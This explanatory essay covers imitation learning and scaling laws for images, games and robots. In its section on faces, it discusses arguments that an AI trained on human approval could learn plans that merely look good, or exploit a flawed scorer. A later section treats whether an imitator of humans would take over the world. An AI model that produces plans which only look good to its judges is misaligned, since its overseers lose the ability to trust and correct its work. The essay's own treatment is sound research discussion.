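| Steps | Slips if the demonstrator's situations never changed (Tε) | Wrong digits in the 0, 1, 0, 1 task | Worst case for behaviour cloning (T²ε) | Bound when mistakes are repairable (5Tε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
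| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 | 5 |

A policy that is right 99.9% of the time on correct histories gets more than a quarter of the digits wrong when it runs on its own for 1,000 steps. The last column is slightly too favorable to DAgger, because the policy may make more errors in the situations it reaches itself than in the demonstrator's. The number of training rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues nevertheless report that DAgger beat earlier methods at a 3D racing game, where the demonstrator was a human, and at Super Mario Bros., where it was a near-optimal planning program.

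DAgger is awkward for the argument from faces because premise 2 relies on records people have left behind, and those records don't show what the people who left them would have done in situations they never met. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that learners need to act during training to see the situations they will meet in use, and that this lets them learn to recover from mistakes. A language model trained only on stored text gets no feedback on its own output, unlike StyleGAN's generator, which got feedback on its own pictures.

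### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun has argued in talks that language models face an even worse, exponential problem. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent one in a thousand chance of being an error, the chance of having made no errors is 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.7% after 5,000. On this view, long chains of thought or action will almost certainly fail unless the error rate is tiny.

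The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000-step task, but all the errors occur in a tenth of the tasks. Then 90% of the tasks contain no errors, rather than the 37% the formula gives.

It also assumes that errors are permanent. If a model with the same e instead had a one in ten chance at each step of detecting an error and getting back on track, it would spend only about 1% of a long task off track. Whether it can recover depends on the task, because a model can correct a line of algebra but can't recall a sent email. Recovery also depends on whether the training data contain examples of repair, which are rare in finished papers.

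LeCun's formula therefore reasonably describes tasks in which one mistake causes failure, but it underestimates the chance of success on most others. It also doesn't specify how small e can become, which matters more than the shape of the curve.

### When longer tasks need not be harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that behaviour cloning can avoid much of the penalty for long tasks without querying the demonstrator. They assume the policy is trained on log loss, the same loss used to train language models, but applied to actions. The older analysis starts from the rate of mistakes per step and assumes the worst about what follows each one. Foster and colleagues instead consider the chance that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in an episode. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, an episode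 with no disagreement goes exactly as it would have with the demonstrator acting.

Their bound is

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / N

R is the largest total reward an episode can give, M is the number of policies that training chooses among, N is the number of demonstrated episodes, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Episode length doesn't appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 1% of R, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the example only illustrates how the formula behaves.

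The overall error can be independent of episode length because a single set of parameters governs every step. A longer episode gives more chances for error, but it also supplies more examples of the same rule, so the error per step (e in LeCun's formula) shrinks about as fast as the number of steps (n) grows.

If the demonstrator is perfectly consistent, prediction loss also limits how often a policy can fail to reproduce a whole episode. The best possible loss is then zero, and a policy with an average loss of d nats per action reproduces all T steps of an episode with probability at least e^(−T×d), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. A loss of 0.0001 guarantees a probability of at least 90% over 1,000 steps. LeCun's exponential decay is therefore the worst case here.

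Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks. Longer episodes didn't worsen the imitator's performance with a simulated walking figure or in the Atari game Beamrider, when total reward was rescaled to make different lengths comparable. The imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so a perfect copy was possible. In another test, the imitator had to close a string of brackets in the correct order. It failed more often on longer strings, and the researchers found that the demonstrator itself needed a more complex network as the strings grew. Many long human projects are probably more like the brackets than the walking figure, because later steps depend on a growing number of earlier ones.

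Human demonstrators also violate the theory's assumptions. People act differently on different days, and the guarantee is much weaker for inconsistent demonstrators, with half the shortfall requiring four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step carries its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total shortfall fixed can again grow with the square of the horizon. People also act on knowledge and feelings that no recording includes, so the network may be unable to represent a policy that matches them. The horizon penalty can then return too, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

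### Actions that are always slightly wrong

A learned policy can press exactly the same key as its demonstrator, but when it turns a steering wheel, its angle will nearly always be slightly off because an angle can take any value. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difference can make errors grow exponentially instead of modestly.

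An error that grows exponentially soon exceeds one that grows with the square of the number of steps. If a policy increases its deviation by 10% at each step, a deviation of one millimetre grows to about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and 14 metres after 100.

Surprisingly, the result holds even for stable systems, in which disturbances die away by themselves, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. The demonstrator can also be simple, with smooth responses and no randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some systems of this kind, every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use that exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also prove that adding the same amount of random noise everywhere doesn't help. The result applies to any method that learns from demonstrations alone, including reinforcement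 learning on stored data.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's behaviour is safe in its own world but would cause instability in the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation of either demonstrator. Any policy that imitates well must therefore risk amplifying its own errors in one of the two worlds.

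The researchers then simulated a difficult system taken from the proof. Ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise as modern image generators do, performed better. It improved again when it executed four or eight actions at a time without new observations, because it couldn't overreact to its own deviations during that time and a stable system could damp them. Taking no action or random actions produced larger errors at first, but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy, because those errors didn't accumulate.

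Engineers usually justify diffusion policies by saying that they can represent several ways of doing a task. Simchowitz and colleagues found a benefit even when the demonstrator used only one way. This is modest evidence that the recipe for generating images transfers to actions, because the technique helped for reasons that had little to do with images.

Plain behaviour cloning can also avoid the exponential growth in errors if the demonstrations are varied enough and the demonstrator's own behaviour keeps the system stable. Without that variety, there are unstable systems on which every method that learns from demonstrations alone fails. Karras and colleagues made faces easier to learn by aligning and cropping their photographs. Tidying demonstrations of actions in a similar way can do harm, because the untidy ones show the policy how to recover from small errors.

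These findings are consistent with those of Foster and colleagues, even though their walking figure also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that bad cases exist, and the walking figure evidently wasn't one. Some engineers cut a joint's range into 256 steps, which produces a policy that isn't smooth, so the proof doesn't cover it. But rounding adds its own errors, and the theory doesn't determine how a given robot will behave. Theory alone therefore shows that low error on recordings isn't always enough for action, and that long sequences of imitated actions don't always fail.

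### Brake lights and hidden prizes

Besides carrying out roughly the right rule imperfectly, a policy can learn the wrong rule from good records. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light may learn to brake whenever it is on. This rule predicts the recordings very well, but the light is a result of braking. When the network drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked yet, so the car doesn't stop.

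A network trained to imitate drivers can learn to brake only when the dashboard's brake light is already on, and this mistake barely affects the prediction loss. If braking lasts 50 video frames, the rule gets 49 of them right and misses only the first, when the car needs to start braking for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard can therefore make the network a better driver, even though it removes information. Any network that receives its own previous actions as input can make the same error, since most actions resemble the one before.

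A perfect predictor wouldn't make this mistake, because the recordings contain the moment when a pedestrian appears and the light is still off. Scaling might therefore fix it eventually, much as Branwen expects rare but difficult words to force a language model to reason. Until then, the incentive to fix it is weak, because the crucial frames contribute little to the average loss. De Haan and colleagues propose a faster remedy, which is to test the possible explanations by questioning the demonstrator or by letting the policy act and seeing how well it does.

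*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes a problem that better prediction doesn't solve. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and a frog is in the other. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the box with the prize, but the recordings don't show how the demonstrator knew. Over many episodes, the prize is in the left box half the time.

A perfect model of these recordings opens the left box half the time. But it has also learned that whoever opens the left box finds the prize there. Having picked left at random, it becomes certain that the prize is on the left:

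- in the recordings, p(prize on the left | demonstrator chose left) = 1
- in use, p(prize on the left | model chose left) = ½

The model treats its own guess as evidence, as though someone better informed had made the choice. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, and it could cause serious harm if the next decision were how much to bet. No demonstrator ever found a frog, so the recordings don't show what to do after finding one.

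An agent should treat its own action as an intervention, which changes the world but gives no evidence about facts that were already settled. It should update its beliefs only on what it observes afterwards. A model can learn this if its training data includes its own choices and the demonstrator's correct response to each. DAgger collects this kind of data.

Written reasoning has the same structure. Much published text comes from people who first looked something up or worked it out. If a language model invents a date, it may then continue as if an informed writer had supplied that date. This is a problem for premise 4 at any scale, because it can happen even when the training text is accurate and the model fits it exactly.

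### Typical faces and the best possible face

Even without these faults, a generator produces typical examples of its training data, but many uses of an agent require something much better. A debate about generated faces began with a question about human values but came to depend on this difference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that human value is fragile. If an AI's goals left out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, the future it created might be almost worthless. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense. A face without a nose doesn't look normal, yet a network trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. She found the generated portraits on one website convincing, though she had once seen a face made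 of neon green goo. She concluded that if AI could learn her values as well as it learns faces, it might act on them better than she does.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that she should look at the possible image that such a model would rate most face-like, rather than at ordinary samples. He expected that image to look monstrous. An AI that pursues a goal as hard as it can will search for the extreme case, and he thought the learned idea of a face, or of a good future, would fail there.

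Others objected that image generators don't work like this. StyleGAN and diffusion models sample from a distribution; they don't search for the image that scores highest as a face. One participant set StyleGAN2's random inputs to zero, the point of highest probability, and got an ordinary face. Soares's defenders replied that this was the wrong kind of maximum. Searching for the image that gets the highest score from the discriminator, or from some other face detector, would probably produce something horrible, and an agent that selects plans by their scores is more like that search than like sampling.

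Both sides are right about the systems they describe, but they disagree about which kind a capable agent would be. In intermediate cases, engineers combine a generator of realistic plans with a separate model that scores them. A participant who defended Grace's comparison noted that giving the scorer more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez, discussing Grace's essay in a recorded conversation, identified a more basic difference. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, so they can recognise nearly every failure, but they are poor judges of plans. A plan may look excellent and have terrible results, so a system trained on human approval could learn to produce plans that merely look good. People are much worse at telling a generated portrait from a photograph, as Kramer and colleagues describe, but that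 is a different skill. Erdil added that a bad portrait does no harm. Failing once in a million attempts would be a great success for an image generator, but might not be for an agent whose failures are disastrous.

Grace and her critics were arguing about whether an AI would want the right things, and only part of their exchange applies to whether it would be competent. Soares's monstrous face depends on a learned scorer with flaws that a search can exploit. In chess, the rules determine who has won, so however hard a program searches for winning moves, it won't find a fake victory. Erdil and Fernandez's point applies more widely, because selecting better outputs than a generator typically produces requires a way to recognise them.

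If one in a hundred of a model's mathematical proofs is correct, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one correct proof, and 300 samples have a 95% chance. A perfect checker would find any correct proof among them. But if the checker accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about one correct proof and five wrong ones out of every 100, so an accepted proof has only a 17% chance of being right. Generating more samples doesn't raise this figure. How much a system can improve on its typical sample therefore depends on the quality of its checker, which learning to draw faces doesn't provide. Checkers are far better for proofs and computer programs than for business strategies or research plans.

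### Whether an imitator can beat its demonstrators

A perfect imitator of one person would succeed exactly as often as that person. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter use a version of this limit to argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not take over the world. No human has done so, so an imitator that did would be easy to tell from a human. They contrast imitators with systems "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

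A commenter objected that people may have failed to take over the world only because they couldn't, so we can infer little from their record about what they would do with greater powers. The commenter still thought imitators were probably safe, because imitation seemed unlikely to give them such powers. If so, the argument from faces is limited, since pure imitation would produce something like a human worker and nothing much stronger.

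Imitation doesn't always limit a model to the skill of the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on records of chess games by players below a chosen rating, and some of the networks played better than any of those players. They did this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. The program raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one.

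Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A network that imitates them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature works like taking a vote among many weak players, so their individual mistakes cancel out. At a temperature of one half, the network plays the best move 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

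The vote fails when many players make the same mistake. If 30% of players find the best move and 50% fall into the same trap, a network sampling at low temperature will fall into the trap every time. Diversity among the demonstrators therefore matters. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on games with a higher rating limit didn't surpass their demonstrators in the same way, which they attributed to less diversity in the data. Such a network can play more consistently than people do, but it has no way to prefer a brilliant move that hardly anyone in its data would consider.

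Lowering the temperature also doesn't always improve quality, because it favours whatever is common. The most common chess move is often good, but the single most probable essay would be very dull and probably very short. Jang's idea of asking for a better result than any in the data would improve quality further if models generalised well enough to deliver it. Otherwise, exceeding the best demonstrators by a wide margin requires feedback from outside the data, such as the search in AlphaGo or the rewards in reinforcement learning.

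So recipe transfer alone could plausibly produce an agent somewhat better than its typical demonstrator, and in favourable cases better than all of them. That would be enough to make a very useful general agent. The ceiling is a problem mainly for people who expect imitation to produce abilities far beyond the human range.

### Why a world model is necessary but may not be enough

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem does not prove the converse, that any system with such a model is a general agent. So even if generators of video and text learn to predict the world, the theorem does not show that they are well on the way to becoming general agents, as the argument from faces would need.

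The proof shows how to recover the predictions from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of attempts. An investigator asks the agent to choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is low and switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 70. The switching point shows that the agent's behaviour depends on a probability of roughly 0.7, even if its program doesn't contain that number. Longer sequences of attempts make the estimate more precise. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, and it assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment.

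The result rules out a general agent that runs on reflexes without a world model. Grace describes a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as raising its hands to its waist if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, and supposes that it could reliably tidy a house. If such a machine could also achieve enough different goals over many steps, its reflexes would have to implicitly contain a world model.

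But premise 4 needs the converse, that a system with a good model of the world will act as a general agent once someone connects it. The theorem doesn't support that. Knowing how the pieces move is necessary for playing chess well, but it isn't enough. A world model predicts the likely result of an action, and something else has to set a goal, think of actions worth considering and compare their results.

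The theorem also concerns predictions of what will happen if the agent takes a given action, whereas a model trained on ordinary video learns what usually comes next. In a recording of a careful driver, braking usually comes just before danger, so a model could learn to predict danger after the brakes go on without learning that braking helps to avoid it.

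## Scaling curves measured on images, video, text and actions

The theory of imitation shows how errors can spread, but only measurement can show how quickly they shrink as models and datasets grow. Since 2020, researchers have trained families of models of different sizes on images, video, speech, video games and robot recordings, and plotted the loss of each. Most of the curves have the same general shape, which supports recipe transfer. But they differ greatly in steepness, and tests show that the resulting agents aren't always capable, even when loss falls steadily.

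### One formula for several kinds of data

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained one architecture, the transformer, on web images, video clips, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. GPT-3 is also a transformer. The models had between about 10,000 and a billion parameters and predicted one item at a time, such as a pixel's colour value, a code for a patch of a video frame, or a character in the answer to an equation.

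In each case the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

C is the computation used for training, C₀ is a fitted constant, L∞ is the floor, and the last term is the reducible loss. The exponent α determines how quickly the reducible loss falls. Halving it takes about 40 times as much computation for images of 8 by 8 pixels (α = 0.19), 60 times for mathematics (α = 0.17), 140 times for video (α = 0.14) and 1,000 times for images of 32 by 32 pixels (α = 0.10). The researchers couldn't find a floor for language, even with data from GPT-3.

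The researchers were more surprised that the best model size grew with computation, C, at a similar rate on every kind of data. It grew roughly as C^0.7, with fitted exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. With ten times as much computation, it is therefore best to train a model about five times as large on about twice as much data, whether the model generates pictures or solves equations.

That number hasn't held up well. The Chinchilla experiments gave about 0.5 for text. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), Pearce, Rashid and colleagues attribute the earlier, higher figure for text largely to leaving some parameters out of the count. Henighan and colleagues counted parameters the same way, so their results across modalities may agree partly because they made the same error on each. The general shape of the curve has held up better. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*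 (2024) reports power laws for an image generator that works from coarse pictures to fine ones.

The mathematics results are a reason for caution about premise 5, which says that the agent would be general. Henighan and colleagues trained models on problems up to a certain difficulty and tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they did better on the familiar ones. Two models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

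The curves also can't all continue forever, because the compute curve eventually falls below the lowest loss that the data curve allows. At least one of them must bend, but Henighan and colleagues didn't know which.

### What a near-perfect picture would cost

A billion-parameter model came within a few nats per image of the floor for 8-by-8 images, which have only 64 pixels. Henighan and colleagues described this as nearly perfect. The table gives their estimates of the computation needed to get within one nat of the floor for a whole image. A petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. In the last two rows, a separate network first compresses the image into a short list of codes, and the transformer predicts the codes.

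| Image | Items to predict | Exponent α | Petaflop-days to get within one nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 0.19 | 1.9 × 10³ |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 0.16 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.10 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 64 × 64 pixels as codes | 256 | 0.11 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 64 × 64 pixels as more codes | 1,024 | 0.12 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The first figure is probably a misprint for 1.9 × 10⁴, because the paper's fits for single pixels and codes reproduce the other four figures but give ten times the printed value for this one. Either way, doubling the width and height of the smallest images multiplies the computation needed by about a million or more. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as Liu assumed, a near-perfect model of 16-by-16 images would need more than 70,000 times as many. The absurdly large figure for 32-by-32 images comes from extending a fitted curve so far that nobody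 should take it literally.

Longer sequences of actions would require much more computation for the same reason, but perhaps not to the same degree. As with text, doubling the length requires halving the reducible loss per item, which multiplies the computation by 2^(1/α). At the exponent for 16-by-16 images, a sequence four times as long would need about 6,000 times as much computation. The actual increase from 16-by-16 to 32-by-32 images is a factor of around 10¹⁶, mostly because α falls from 0.16 to 0.10. It falls because the finer images also contain detail that is harder to learn. A longer task might therefore need only the extra computation due to its length if it keeps using the same skills, but far more if it keeps introducing new kinds of problem.

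The results for coded images suggest that compression can avoid much of this computation. A 64-by-64 image compressed into 256 codes needs about eleven orders of magnitude less computation than a 32-by-32 image in raw pixels, because the compression discards fine detail. An agent can similarly save computation by choosing among actions such as "open the file" instead of predicting every mouse movement.

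Generators also don't need to be near-perfect to be useful, as Henighan and colleagues point out. Generated portraits can fool viewers without matching the distribution of real ones, but how much error is acceptable in an agent depends on its task.

### Training on several kinds of data at once

Similar curves for separate models don't show that one model can learn everything together, as a general agent presumably must. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments at Meta to find out when training on one kind of data helps a model learn another. They used seven kinds, none of them actions: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, computer code and chemical formulas for molecules. The models had 8 million to 30 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens, and the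 researchers measured only their loss.

The first experiments used one kind of data at a time. The Chinchilla formula fitted each kind, but the exponent for model size was 0.37 for code and molecules, 0.18 for text, 0.13 for images and 0.12 for images with captions. Halving the loss due to limited model size therefore takes about 6 times as many parameters for code, nearly 50 times for text and 200 times for images. The curve for one modality is thus a poor guide to how many more parameters another will need, even though both follow the same formula.

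For two kinds of data together, the researchers proposed:

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − K + A/N^α + B/D^β

K is the maximum benefit of training on both kinds of data together. The last two terms measure the harm from competition between them for one network's capacity and training, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the total number of tokens D grow. Small models therefore tend to do worse on a mixture than separate models would, and large ones may do better.

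The formula predicted that a joint model of speech and text would begin to outperform separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it did. This tested the formula on a model larger than those used to fit it, although speech and text are a favourable pair because both consist of words. Smaller models learned less smoothly. In one run, progress on speech stopped for about 15,000 training steps while the model continued to improve on text.

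Images and their captions can share little information. Henighan and colleagues estimated that a caption gave their best models about 8 nats of information about a 32-by-32-pixel image, and that the image provided about as much information as two or three words. Larger images would contain more, but a model won't learn much about text from images unless the two are closely related.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) updates this work for models trained on images and text from the beginning. Their scaling curves resembled those of text-only models, with slightly different exponents depending on the data. Networks that process images and text together from the first layer performed about as well as networks with a separate part for images, and the simpler, fully shared design had a slight advantage at small compute budgets. This is good evidence for recipe transfer between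 images and text, since engineers didn't need a separate component for images.

### Curves for games and robots

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured both loss and success in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*. They trained behaviour-cloning agents on eight Atari games and on NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which early decisions can matter thousands of steps later. The Atari demonstrations came from agents trained with reinforcement learning, and the NetHack demonstrations came from AutoAscend, a hand-written program that supplied 55 billion samples of play.

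The loss fell along a power law plus a constant in every game, and game scores improved smoothly as it fell. In Atari, nearly all the best imitators reached their demonstrators' scores and then stopped improving. In NetHack, the best model scored 7,784 with one type of character, compared with 4,504 for the previous best agent trained only on recordings. AutoAscend's recorded games averaged 17,274, and the human average across all characters is around 127,000. The fitted curve for scores flattened well below AutoAscend's level.

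Missing information may explain part of this. AutoAscend keeps track of the past and consults its inventory, and the models' loss improved when the researchers gave them a longer history and the inventory. If the missing information matters, a larger network with the same inputs would never have caught up with AutoAscend, however closely its loss followed the scaling curve.

Pearce and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, used recordings of human players instead. The developer of *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game, gave them 8.6 years of recorded play, including the buttons pressed. The researchers trained world models, which predict what will appear on the screen next, and other models that predict the player's next action. They found power laws for both, and also for world models trained on 14 days of recordings from a robot arm.

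The best model size for a given amount of compute, C, differed sharply, however. With each screen image cut into 540 tokens, the best size grew as C^0.62 for a world model and as C^0.32 for a policy with the same architecture and data. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best world model had 110 million parameters and the best policy had 11 million.

Pearce and colleagues suggest two causes. Only 16 of the 556 tokens in each step describe the action, so the policy gets a training signal from about 3% of the data. Players can also take the same action for different reasons, such as walking forward to chase an enemy, flee from one or reach a checkpoint. To imitate both conditions, they trained tiny models on Shakespeare's text, scoring only one character in 16 and then replacing the correct character with one of two broad classes. The exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15. When they compressed each screen image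 in the game into a single input, the policy's exponent rose to 0.66. So even on one dataset, the curve for predicting images doesn't determine the curve for predicting actions.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested real robots, using more than 40,000 demonstrations collected with a handheld gripper and more than 15,000 trials. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. The researchers varied the number of training rooms and objects from 1 to 32, then scored each policy in new rooms or with new objects. The score rose roughly as a power law in the number of rooms and objects. Once there were enough demonstrations for each room and object, further demonstrations made almost no difference. With 32 rooms, a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per object, policies succeeded about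 90% of the time in new rooms with new objects. But each policy did only one task, and the researchers left generalisation to new tasks for later work.

The largest claims come from companies. Generalist AI says it trained its GEN-0 models on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects. It reports that models with a billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. It also reports that prediction error after further training on a task follows L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the amount of pretraining data, but it doesn't give a value for α. The formula has no floor, so error would fall toward zero with enough data, which can't be right if people do the same job in different ways. In the company's blind tests on real robots, more pretraining data raised the average success rate, with peaks of 99% in some cases. The survey *Physical AI*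 (2026) notes that these results haven't been peer reviewed.

| Data | Largest scale | Exponent | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a program's play | 200 million parameters in the main fits, 55 billion samples | Best model size: 0.61 by loss, 0.51 by score | Loss and game score |
| *Bleeding Edge*, next image | 894 million parameters, up to 8.6 years of play | Best model size: 0.49 or 0.62, depending on image coding | Loss, with some checks of video quality |
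| *Bleeding Edge*, next action | Up to 8.6 years of play | Best model size: 0.32 or 0.66, depending on architecture | Loss only |
| Pouring water, placing a mouse | 32 rooms and 32 objects | Rough power law in rooms and objects | Scores on real robots |
| GEN-0 (company's claims) | 7 billion parameters, 270,000 hours | Power law in data, no value in the text | Prediction error and some success rates on real robots |

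Apart from GEN-0, these experiments are small. The largest training run by Pearce and colleagues used about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of Liu's figure for GPT-4.

Work in 2026 has begun to fill the gap between the academic studies and the companies. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports scaling curves for world models trained on recordings from several kinds of real robot, and says the improvement carries over to planning. That is more useful evidence than loss alone, because planning requires the model to compare the results of different actions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a policy trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories and examines whether scaling in pretraining improves the robot's performance after further training.

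### Why a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee success

Pearce and colleagues make the best case for trusting loss as a measure of performance. They reanalysed the results of Tuyls and colleagues and found correlations between loss and game score stronger than −0.94 in every environment they examined. They argue that earlier reports of weak correlations came from small, fixed datasets, which a model can partly memorise. When every training example is new, they expect a lower loss to mean that the model has learned more about behaviour.

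This is convincing for simple games with skilled demonstrators. But a strong correlation across models of very different sizes only shows that better predictors tend to be better players, not how good the best one will be. Tuyls and colleagues predicted almost exactly the loss of a NetHack model trained with more computation than any model used in their fits, but their agents still fell far short of AutoAscend.

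The same study shows that the model size that minimises loss can differ from the one that maximises the game score. According to its fitted curves, the best size with 40 billion samples is 138 million parameters for loss, more than four times the 32 million that is best for score.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that prediction error on held-out demonstrations often didn't correlate with how well real robots performed. The error was the average squared difference between predicted and recorded actions, which can favour bad behaviour. Suppose half the demonstrators move the gripper around the left side of a mug and half around the right. The single prediction with the lowest squared error averages the two paths and runs into the mug.

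Generalist AI promotes scaling curves, but it judges its models on more than prediction error. A second measure penalises a model for producing actions unlike any the demonstrators took. According to the company, models with low error on both measures tend to respond best to further imitation training, while models with high prediction error but few such actions can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning because they retain more varied behaviour.

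Long tasks also make the relation between error and success very uneven. For a job with 50 steps in which any slip causes failure, LeCun's formula gives:

| Chance of a slip at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.02% | 99% |

If the slip rate falls as a smooth power law with more data, success stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly, and then approaches 100% very slowly. With an exponent of 0.3, going from 61% to 99% requires about 460,000 times as much data. Robots that can try again do much better, but the last few percentage points matter commercially. When Generalist AI released GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0, it conceded that some tasks need success rates above 99% to be useful, according to The Robot Report. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that research on scaling in robotics has concentrated on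 breadth, meaning new objects, rooms and tasks. It treats precision as a largely separate problem with its own scaling law.

*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that most robot scaling laws describe how policies improve before deployment, or how extra computation helps during one episode. They don't describe how well a robot does when it keeps learning from its own experience and then faces a different job.

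### How much recorded action exists

Scaling a policy takes data as well as computation. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and chief scientist of two robotics companies, argues that robots have far too little data, comparing robotics with large models of images and text in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). According to NYU's announcement of his talk, *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), those models' training data amounts to around 100,000 years when words and images are converted into time. For text, van der Hoeven explains in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, this is the time a person would take to read it. At 250 words a minute without a break, 100,000 years of reading comes to about 13 trillion words.

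Recorded action is much scarcer:

| Recordings | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm data used by Pearce and colleagues | about 340 | 0.04 |
| *Bleeding Edge* play | about 75,000 | 8.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 | 11 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | 57 |

The press article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports the GEN-1 figure, which is the company's claim. On these numbers, the largest robot dataset is still about 1,750 times smaller than Goldberg's estimate for images and text. The announcement of another Goldberg talk, MIT's *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), describes a 100,000-fold gap. That would be right if robot models had about one year of data, so it looks out of date for the largest private collections.

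Generalist AI titled one section of its GEN-0 announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", which is effectively the opposite of Goldberg's view, though the announcement doesn't name him. The company said it was adding 10,000 hours of data a week, a rate that would account for nearly all the growth in its dataset between GEN-0 and GEN-1, released five months later. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. The company expected the rate to rise, but it would have to rise enormously to match the supply of text.

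It is less clear whether robots need that much. Reading time is an odd unit for comparing sentences with arm movements, and the experiments with pouring water suggest that variety matters more than hours. Four people collected enough data for two new tasks in one afternoon. If every task took 16 hours of human work, 10,000 tasks would take 160,000 hours, which is less than the number of hours in GEN-0's dataset. But that approach produces 10,000 separate skills, each for a task somebody thought of in advance, and a general agent also has to handle tasks that nobody anticipated.

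Counting hours of recordings can also overstate the supply of data. *Physical AI* points out that robot trajectories are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a formula developed for language models trained repeatedly on the same text also predicted the loss of its robot models. In that formula, each repetition adds less than the one before.

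Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to build robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work. Sales would pay for the recordings, and better data would make the robots more useful. His companies would benefit, but the approach does address the cost of operators and of resetting the scene after every attempt, which people who collect text don't face.

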